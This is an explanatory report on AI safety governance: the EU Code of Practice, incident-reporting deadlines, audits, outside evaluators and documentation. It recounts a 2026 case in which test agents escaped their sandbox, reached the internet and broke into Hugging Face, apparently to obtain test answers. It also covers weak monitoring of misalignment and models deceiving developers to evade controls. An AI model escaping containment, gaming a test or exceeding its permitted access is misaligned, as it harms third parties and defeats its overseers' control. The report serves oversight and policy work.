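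Claims that safeguards are durable also need careful testing. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined earlier safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that modest changes to the test could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish weights should assume that someone will remove any safeguard added after the main training. If the risk would be unacceptable without that safeguard, the developer cannot justify publishing under the Code's rule on accepting risk.

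### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor a model for signs that its risks have become unacceptable, from the day it goes on the market until they retire it. The Code's examples include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. Signatories can also monitor the model's hidden chain of thought, the written reasoning that users do not see. They give outside evaluators free access to the model for this monitoring, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier model.

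If a company runs its own products on the model, it has to monitor the model there too. It sees less of what happens in other firms' products. The developer of the model behind the medical chatbot might see a question about doses in its interface, but only the health firm and the clinic would learn that a patient took the wrong one. The Code therefore has each signatory tell downstream companies, users and others how to report serious incidents to it or to the authorities.

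Monitoring also needs someone with the authority and willingness to act on an alert. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the research network, but staff misjudged what it had found. They traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using a software service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made repairs, but it resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

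### Who must report an incident, and how fast

Commitment 9 of the Code sets four deadlines for a first incident report. The two American state laws in the table cover fewer kinds of event, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
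| Code of Practice | The same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | The same | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | The same | A death | The same | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | The same | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | The same | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
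| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving it, adds an analysis of the causes and any related near misses. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies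 less reluctant to report.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring

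A California Assembly analysis of the bill described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a gang stole a leading model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, a signatory of the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office. In California, the theft alone would not count as a critical safety incident, even though a warning is most useful just after a theft.

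The 24-hour rule, in the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, is stricter than anything in the Code. It lets the developer report to any suitable authority that can respond to the danger. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that ordinary reports go to a confidential portal. Members of the public can also use it. Large developers also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. From January 2027, the state will publish only an anonymised annual report, so the public may not learn of an incident for many months and may never learn whose model was involved.

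### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. They escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
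| 8 July | Agents began exploiting a flaw that gave them access to the internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published its first account | An autonomous AI agent had broken in, and nobody knew whose it was |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network | Nothing |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face | Nothing |
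| 21 July | OpenAI published its first account | The agents were OpenAI's |
| 28 July | OpenAI updated its account | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed separate incidents | Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests |

The public first heard of the intrusion from the victim, which had detected and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the level of detail in the two companies' accounts in late July. OpenAI later published a long technical report and asked the outside groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

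No California law required any of this. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require a report because the hack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen SB 53.

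The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event much better. If that category's five-day limit applied and OpenAI first became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, a first report was due by 25 July. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI therefore seems to have given notice in time, although the officials did not say whether the notice included everything the Code requires in a first report.

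A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't make the company detect it sooner. Agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to Hugging Face. A standard could require companies to set a maximum time for detecting an escape from a sandbox, and to stage escapes to test whether they can meet that limit. It could also require them to report escapes even when nobody outside the company is harmed. The Code calls for reporting near misses only as background to a serious incident, so the AI Office might never learn of an escape that a company contained in time.

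The case also exposes a conflict between testing and containment. OpenAI had switched off its production filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and the Code expects evaluators to use versions with few safeguards. With the filters off, much more depended on the sandbox. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Evaluators could keep such monitoring on without letting it block the model's answers, so that it alerts staff and stops the test only when an agent leaves the permitted network.

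### The Commission's follow-up

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By 26 August, the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Commissioner Virkkunen said the subjects included security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of models.

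According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests about the incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption excludes both incidents.

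*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A research exemption is meant to let companies experiment before they put a product on the market. It is hard to see why it should cover damage to a company that took no part in the experiment. The Code applies to a model's whole life, but it cannot settle whether the exemption covers such damage, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

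As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the two companies' replies. Proceedings could begin in December or January, and a company found in breach could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

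## Who is responsible inside the company, and who checks from outside

The alert that OpenAI's staff misjudged in June 2026 shows why companies need to decide in advance who has the authority to stop a test or a release. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice covers this. Other parts of the Code provide for outside evaluators, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

### Four responsibilities

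Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it also describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure. The table applies that arrangement to a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 employees.

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who holds it in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk | The board's risk committee |
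| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | The heads of research and product, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners, checks their work and conducts risk assessments | A chief risk officer who runs no research or products |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

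Suppose the head of research wants to release a model in March, and a late test shows that it is close to a dangerous tier. Because she owns the risk, she has to propose safeguards or a delay. The chief risk officer also assesses the risk, but isn't responsible for launching the product. The board's committee can hear from both, and the head of internal audit later tells the board whether the company followed its own framework.

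Measure 8.1 does not specify who decides if the two executives disagree. A company could appoint a chief risk officer who has no power to delay anything and still match the arrangement on paper. A standard could require companies to name the person who makes the final decision, and to record any objection and the reason for overruling it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment, concentrating on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule, and applies the EU principle that a rule should be read in a way that makes it effective. The report also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist for Measure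 8.1. It is harder to see from such a checklist whether the holder of a post has ever changed a decision than whether the post exists.

Measure 8.2 requires the board and senior managers to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. A risk team needs computing power before a launch to test the model in time.

Under Measure 8.3, companies promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs the Code suggests include staff using the internal reporting channels and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. If nobody reports a concern all year, a survey can help show whether there was nothing to report or people were afraid to report it.

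The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) objects that the Code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes and ideas of responsibility. The objection has some merit for a company with an unusual structure, but Measure 8.1 lets companies allocate the four responsibilities differently to suit them. A bigger limitation is that Commitment 8 binds only signatories. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

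### Standards for organisations and standards for products

Commitment 8 resembles a management-system standard, which sets out the policies, roles, procedures and internal checks an organisation should have, whereas a product standard sets out what the product itself must do. In the medical example, a management-system standard would require the health firm to have a procedure for testing its chatbot before each update. A product standard might limit how often the chatbot may give a wrong dose. A firm that ran its procedure well but tested against a lenient target could meet the management-system standard and still sell a dangerous chatbot.

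ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both management-system standards, but they have different purposes. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* describes EN 18286 as intended for "EU AI Act regulatory purposes".

| | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
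| Starting point | The organisation's own objectives | The quality management duties in Article 17 of the AI Act |
| What it protects | Whatever the organisation's objectives cover, with a duty to consider effects on people and society | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Legal effect in the EU | None of its own | Presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers |

The Commission found the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act, and the definition of risk shows why. The international standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad and can include lost sales, whereas the Act counts only harm. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must assess how its AI could affect people, but it has much more freedom than the Act allows to decide which effects are tolerable and which controls to apply. Article 17 of the Act also requires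 specific procedures that a general standard does not need, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

EN 18286 does not contain all the substantive requirements either. Nannini and colleagues list separate drafts for subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity. Those drafts were still unfinished in October 2026, so although a company could already organise its work by a cited standard, it had none to follow for risk management itself.

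### Evaluation, audit and certification

Outsiders can check a company in three main ways. In an external evaluation, they test a model, for instance to see whether it can help a novice plan an attack. An audit is broader, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a third party using non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. In certification, an outside body formally states that an organisation or product meets a named standard.

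The imagined laboratory could be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and still have a model that fails an external evaluation. Its model could also pass the evaluation while thieves are copying the weights, since testing a model would not reveal the theft. An auditor with access to security records might find the theft, but only if the audit covered security.

### The Code's rules for outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, in addition to running their own tests. Similarly safe models are exempt. Signatories may also proceed without outside evaluators if they started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable.

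Besides expertise, outside evaluators must have their own security procedures and agree to protect any confidential information they need access to. The company must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without express permission, because it could later train a model on the questions. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within the limits of confidentiality. The company includes any of their reports that are available in the Model Report it gives the AI Office.

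In July 2026, the AI Office held a workshop on a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns, including about how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office may still change its views. The proposal applies to evaluators hired by companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop specifies that it does not cover experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate a model.

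Stricter criteria could make it easier for a company to say that it found no qualified evaluator, because fewer organisations would qualify. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers. If 15 providers each released one new model a year and needed outside tests for the four compulsory risks, evaluators would need to do 60 evaluations a year, most of them lasting at least 20 business days. The AI Office could publish a list of qualified evaluators and ask any company that used the exception which of them it had approached.

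### Who pays and who gets in

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants polluted less.

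A lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch than a lenient pollution auditor, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument can measure whether a company's argument about a model is adequate. How auditors are paid therefore matters more for AI, and paying them from a central fund would be as practical for 15 AI companies as for hundreds of factories. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that oversees the auditors themselves.

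The other main dispute is over how much access outside evaluators should have. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, welcomes calls by leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, to speak directly to the board, and to publish their findings after a time-limited process for redacting sensitive details. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and not to receive any payment that depends on their findings. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that could gain work from such arrangements, but the conditions would also restrict how those organisations earn money.

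In January 2027, the AI Office will hold a workshop on these embedded evaluations. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks, among other things, who should grade the evaluators, how long a company may delay publication, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. People who spend a year in a laboratory learn more about it than visitors do, but they may grow reluctant to criticise colleagues they like. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

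### Levels of assurance and the Illinois law

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels because two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different evidence. At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are at most about a year behind the most capable, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

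These labels would stop a company from presenting a light review as a thorough one. But a reader who sees "level 1" might not realise that a company willing to deceive its auditors could probably still pass.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

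A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as the powers of a risk committee. It suits models less well because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. If an auditor finished in January and the company released a new model in February, the public could be left relying on the old findings for eleven months. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major releases and serious incidents, continuous automated checks, and a rule that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

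### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let the evaluation organisation METR review several of its risk reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's case that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models automating research and development was very low. METR had access to additional non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated.

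A later review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. On that reasoning, the company could not reuse its argument for a much more capable model.

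Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could not have discovered this. This is the best argument in this case for giving outsiders access to confidential material.

The review still relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not check the report's claims against the company's logs. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but other companies may use such powers. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

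For its next review, METR received the private version of the report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold triggers stronger measures only once someone declares that a model has crossed it, so how the company interprets its own evidence can matter as much as where it set the threshold. All these reviews concern one company that agreed to outside review. They show that reviewers can find weak arguments, but not how often they would do so at other companies or whether their findings prevent harm.

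### Do management-system standards change outcomes?

Researchers have studied whether certified management systems reduce harm in other industries, but there is no comparable evidence yet for AI companies. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification records with US government data on workplace injuries to study OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the standard's effect. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

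A general quality standard seems to do less for safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The two studies used different samples and methods, so something other than the choice of standard may explain the difference in their results. Still, they give some support to the Commission's decision to request a standard aimed at harm to people instead of adopting one built around an organisation's objectives.

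The injury result applies only partly to AI. Factories have known hazards and frequent accidents, so managers can see whether a new procedure works and correct it. Even if accidents were independent, researchers would need about 350 of them in the comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Eighteen factories with 20 accidents each per year would reach that number in a year. If each AI company had one serious incident every five years, a comparison group of ten uncertified companies would take 175 years to reach it, and researchers would also need a similar number of certified companies.

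Researchers could instead count more common events, such as sandbox escapes, or measure how long companies take to fix reported flaws. Companies would need to record these in the same way whether or not they were certified. Otherwise, a company that introduced a good reporting system might appear to become less safe only because it noticed more problems.

Insurers could give companies a reason to produce such data. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose that insurers share incident records and consider audits against standards when deciding whom to cover. The paper cites a precedent from medicine, where the Closed Claims Project used pooled malpractice data to develop best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. The paper's lead author works for an AI insurance company. Its figures suggest that insurers overestimate how well their customers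 manage AI risk. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed it adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Insurers could easily repeat that mistake if they accepted certificates without looking at incident records.

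## What documentation and transparency mean, and for whom

A company can document something thoroughly and still leave most people uninformed. Anthropic, for instance, showed METR examples that it did not show the public.

A single test result can show the difference. Suppose the developer of the model behind the medical chatbot wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer asks it 200 multiple-choice questions about why virology experiments fail. Science undergraduates average 60%, and the developer decides in advance that a score below that would rule out expert-level help. The model answers 136 questions correctly with its filters off (68%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points) and eight with them on (4%), because the filters block most of the questions.

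*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, uses a similar example. It would treat a score above the threshold as minor evidence of danger that calls for further testing.

### Four terms

Documentation is a record that describes a product, or the work of producing that record. Disclosure means giving information to people outside the company, whether one regulator or everyone. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) defines transparency as the property that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". Explainability concerns the reasons for a particular output. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving people an understandable justification for a model's decision.

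Each of the four can exist without the others.

| Situation | Documentation by the developer | Disclosure by the developer | Transparency for the public | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer locks a complete file on the biology test in a safe | Yes | No | No | No |
| The developer publishes the model's weights without any description | No | Yes | No | No |
| The developer records nothing, but outside researchers run their own test and announce the result | No | No | Yes | No |
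| A tool shows an engineer which words led the model to one answer, and nobody saves the finding | No | No | No | Yes |

Companies have documented risks internally without disclosing them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the asbestos and energy industries publicly promoted their products as harmless even though their own research contradicted this.

Definitions of transparency differ in what they require of a company. Germany's information security office, the BSI, defines it as providing information about an AI system's whole life cycle and surroundings, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. A company could claim to meet that definition by posting thousands of pages of unsorted test logs. The ISO/IEC definition requires that people receive information relevant to them. This is a better goal but harder to check, because someone has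 to find out what each group needs.

### The process and the artefact

In July 2026, NIST published a draft standard on documenting datasets and models for the public. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) distinguishes the documentation process from the documentation artefact. The process consists of the activities and decisions that produce and maintain a record. For the biology test, it includes choosing what to record, collecting details from the people who ran the test and updating the record when the model changes. The artefact is the finished record, such as a PDF or a web page.

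The draft sorts the effects of documentation into three kinds. Effects of the process are those that would still occur if the company threw the record away before release. Effects of the artefact are those that would still occur if an accurate record appeared without any work. Other effects depend on both.

| Source of the effect | Outcomes in NIST's draft | Example from the biology test |
|---|---|---|
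| Process | Use of staff and money, collaboration, internal decisions, speed of release | While writing the record, staff notice that some questions have wrong answer keys |
| Artefact | Reuse of the model or dataset by others, misuse and attacks | The health firm reads the result and keeps the filters on |
| Both | Accountability, privacy, protection of company secrets, legal obligations, trust | A manager who has to publish the reasons for a release thinks them through, and outsiders can then dispute them |

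Amironesei and Dunietz call these outcomes "dimensions" because each can turn out well or badly. Documentation can delay a release by adding steps, or speed it up by helping staff find information. Trust can grow even if outsiders never see the record, as long as they know the company went through the process. The drawback is that a company could gain trust from a process that nobody outside has checked. The draft describes these effects but doesn't measure them, so a company can't use it to judge whether another week of documentation is worth the delay.

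Amironesei and Dunietz regard transparency as an intermediate effect rather than one of the outcomes, because documentation changes what people know, which changes what they do. Learning that the unfiltered model scored 68% gives the health firm a reason to keep the filters and a criminal group a reason to steal the weights. More transparency can therefore make things better or worse, depending on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

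On this view, a company would need to show that its documentation helped someone make a better decision. Counting pages or downloads would not be enough. One objection is that people may be entitled to some information regardless of how they use it. A novelist might reasonably want to know whether a company trained its model on her books, even if she never intends to sue.

### The main documents

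Five kinds of document come up most often in discussions of general-purpose AI.

| Document | What it describes | Main readers | What it might contain about the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's origin, contents and limits | People who train or test models with the data | Who wrote the 200 questions, and who checked the answers |
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limits | Developers, researchers and the public | The score of 68% |
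| System card | A model together with its filters, tools and instructions | The same | The scores of 68% and 4% |
| Model Report | A company's case that a model's systemic risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office | Both scores, the methods and the reasons for release |
| Training-data summary | The main sources of a model's training content | Copyright holders, downstream providers, researchers and the public | Nothing about the test, but perhaps the names of scientific websites used in training |

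Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 and published the final version of their paper in 2021. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in a paper posted in 2018 and presented in 2019. Their examples were models with one narrow task, such as detecting smiles in photographs, for which a card of a page or two was enough. System cards came later, as companies began to sell products that combined a model with other software. Some of these cards run to more than a hundred pages.

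Gipiškis and colleagues include dataset documentation in their catalogue because it lets people know a dataset's limitations in advance and helps them choose the right data for a given use.

Sources use the term "model report" for different documents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it for a public model card or system card. In the Code of Practice, the Model Report is a confidential document for the AI Office, although the company may also have to publish a summary.

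NIST's draft defines a model as its architecture and weights, which excludes filters. It does not cover whole systems because practices for documenting them are less mature. In the biology test, the 68% figure describes the model by this definition, which is what a thief who copied the weights would have, and the 4% figure describes the system an ordinary chatbot user would encounter.

### How ISO/IEC 12792 sorts the information

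ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, is a classification of the information that people might want about an AI system. SC 42 prepared it together with JTC 21. It has four levels:

- **Context** covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices. It could include the working conditions of the people who graded the biology test.
- **System** covers intended and excluded uses, logging and performance. The filters and the score of 4% belong here.
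- **Model** covers algorithms, computing hardware, the data used and how correct the results are. The 68% belongs here.
- **Dataset** covers where data came from, its biases and how people prepared it. The 200 questions belong here.

The draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), explains that datasets have their own level partly because several AI systems can reuse the same dataset. The published version has a clause on constraints on disclosure that is not listed in the draft's table of contents.

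A shared taxonomy helps people notice gaps. An auditor could go through the headings and ask why a company has written nothing about excluded uses. But two companies could use the same headings and disclose very different amounts of information. ISO/IEC intends the taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards, which would have to specify who receives which information.

### One result, four readers

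The developer's engineers, the AI Office, the health firm and the public all have some use for the biology result, and the versions in the table would serve their different purposes.

| Reader | What they learn | What they do not learn | What they need it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | All the questions and answers, the prompts, the settings and the exact version of the model | Nothing that bears on the test | Repeating the test and fixing faults |
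| AI Office | Both scores, the methods, the comparison with undergraduates, a random sample of answers and the reasons for release | The other answers, unless it asks for them | Judging whether the risk is acceptable |
| Health firm | The test could not rule out expert-level help, and the filters that block it may also block real clinical questions | The questions, and any methods of getting round the filters | Keeping the filters on and warning clinics about wrongful refusals |
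| Public | Both scores, the threshold, the margin of error and a sample question with the dangerous details removed | Names of pathogens and laboratory procedures | Comparing companies and disputing their conclusions |

Signatories of the Code give the European Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 20 of an evaluation's 200 questions had wrong answer keys, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a result is important. It can receive sensitive details because EU law requires it to keep them confidential.

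The public version in the table goes further than the Code requires. Under Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies must publish only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove details to protect their safeguards and sensitive commercial information.

McCaslin and colleagues want the public to know how many questions a test had, which score would have been reassuring and whether the company chose that score in advance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company would give it to an independent body, such as a national AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report, so readers would have to trust that body as well as the company.

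Separate versions make it easier to mislead people without lying. A public report that gave only the 4% would be accurate, but readers would not learn what the model could do if someone got past the filters. McCaslin and colleagues cite reporting only results with safeguards on as a known problem. A company can reduce the danger by writing every version from the same internal record and stating in each one what kind of information it has left out.

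Readers' needs depend on their task as well as their group. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy. Policymakers attached more importance than the others to training data and independent audits, while users cared more about sources. For an everyday question, 12% of users ranked limits on what the AI should be used for among the three most useful kinds of information, compared with 44% for a health question. The sample came mainly from an online survey platform and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the higher share for the health question suggests that a medical chatbot should display its limits more prominently than a general one.

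### The costs of disclosure

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary for this reason, but notes that they make it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the models. The objection is stronger for methods than for results, because a competitor could learn a lot from a training recipe or a new way of drawing out a model's abilities, but very little from a score of 68%.

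The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to reveal more about large public datasets than about data they license, since the owners of licensed data are already parties to a contract. Companies do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against requiring disclosure of pretraining data for now, partly because researchers do not yet have clear methods for interpreting it. This is a good reason when the goal is to predict whether a model will treat people fairly, but a weaker one when a publisher only wants to know whether a company copied its website.

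Documentation can also threaten privacy, because a detailed description of a dataset can expose the people in it. Amironesei and Dunietz add that compiling the documentation can itself do harm, because staff who gather information in one place may be able to identify people. But compiling it can also show a company that it needs to anonymise the data better, so keeping no record would not be a safe alternative.

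Disclosure can also help attackers. The sample question in the public report might point someone to a useful technique, and a high score might attract people who had not thought of misusing the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that companies can publish general details about risks without weakening security. It also cites experience in computer security, where hiding flaws has worked badly and coordinated disclosure has made systems safer.

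This reply works well for a flaw in a filter, because the developer can fix it before publishing the details. It works less well for instructions on handling a pathogen, since no software update can make them harmless. A sensible rule would be to publish scores and methods by default and withhold anything that would help someone carry out the dangerous task.

A company could avoid many of these drawbacks by informing only regulators, but regulators have limited staff and may miss errors that others would notice. The California report argues that disclosure is much more likely to improve accountability if journalists, researchers and civil society can use the information too.

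Documentation also takes staff time, which is a greater burden for small companies. If a set of documents takes 400 hours and a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, the documents take up about 0.02% of annual working time at a company with 1,000 staff, but 2.4% at a company with ten. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* warns that broad requirements could concentrate power in large companies. The Code lets smaller signatories put less detail in their Model Reports.

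The reporting burden also depends on whether the developer has already done the work it must describe. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers to their 28 reporting criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. A developer that had compared its model with undergraduates could report the comparison in minutes, but one that had not would have to explain why and offer readers another point of comparison.

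## Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model

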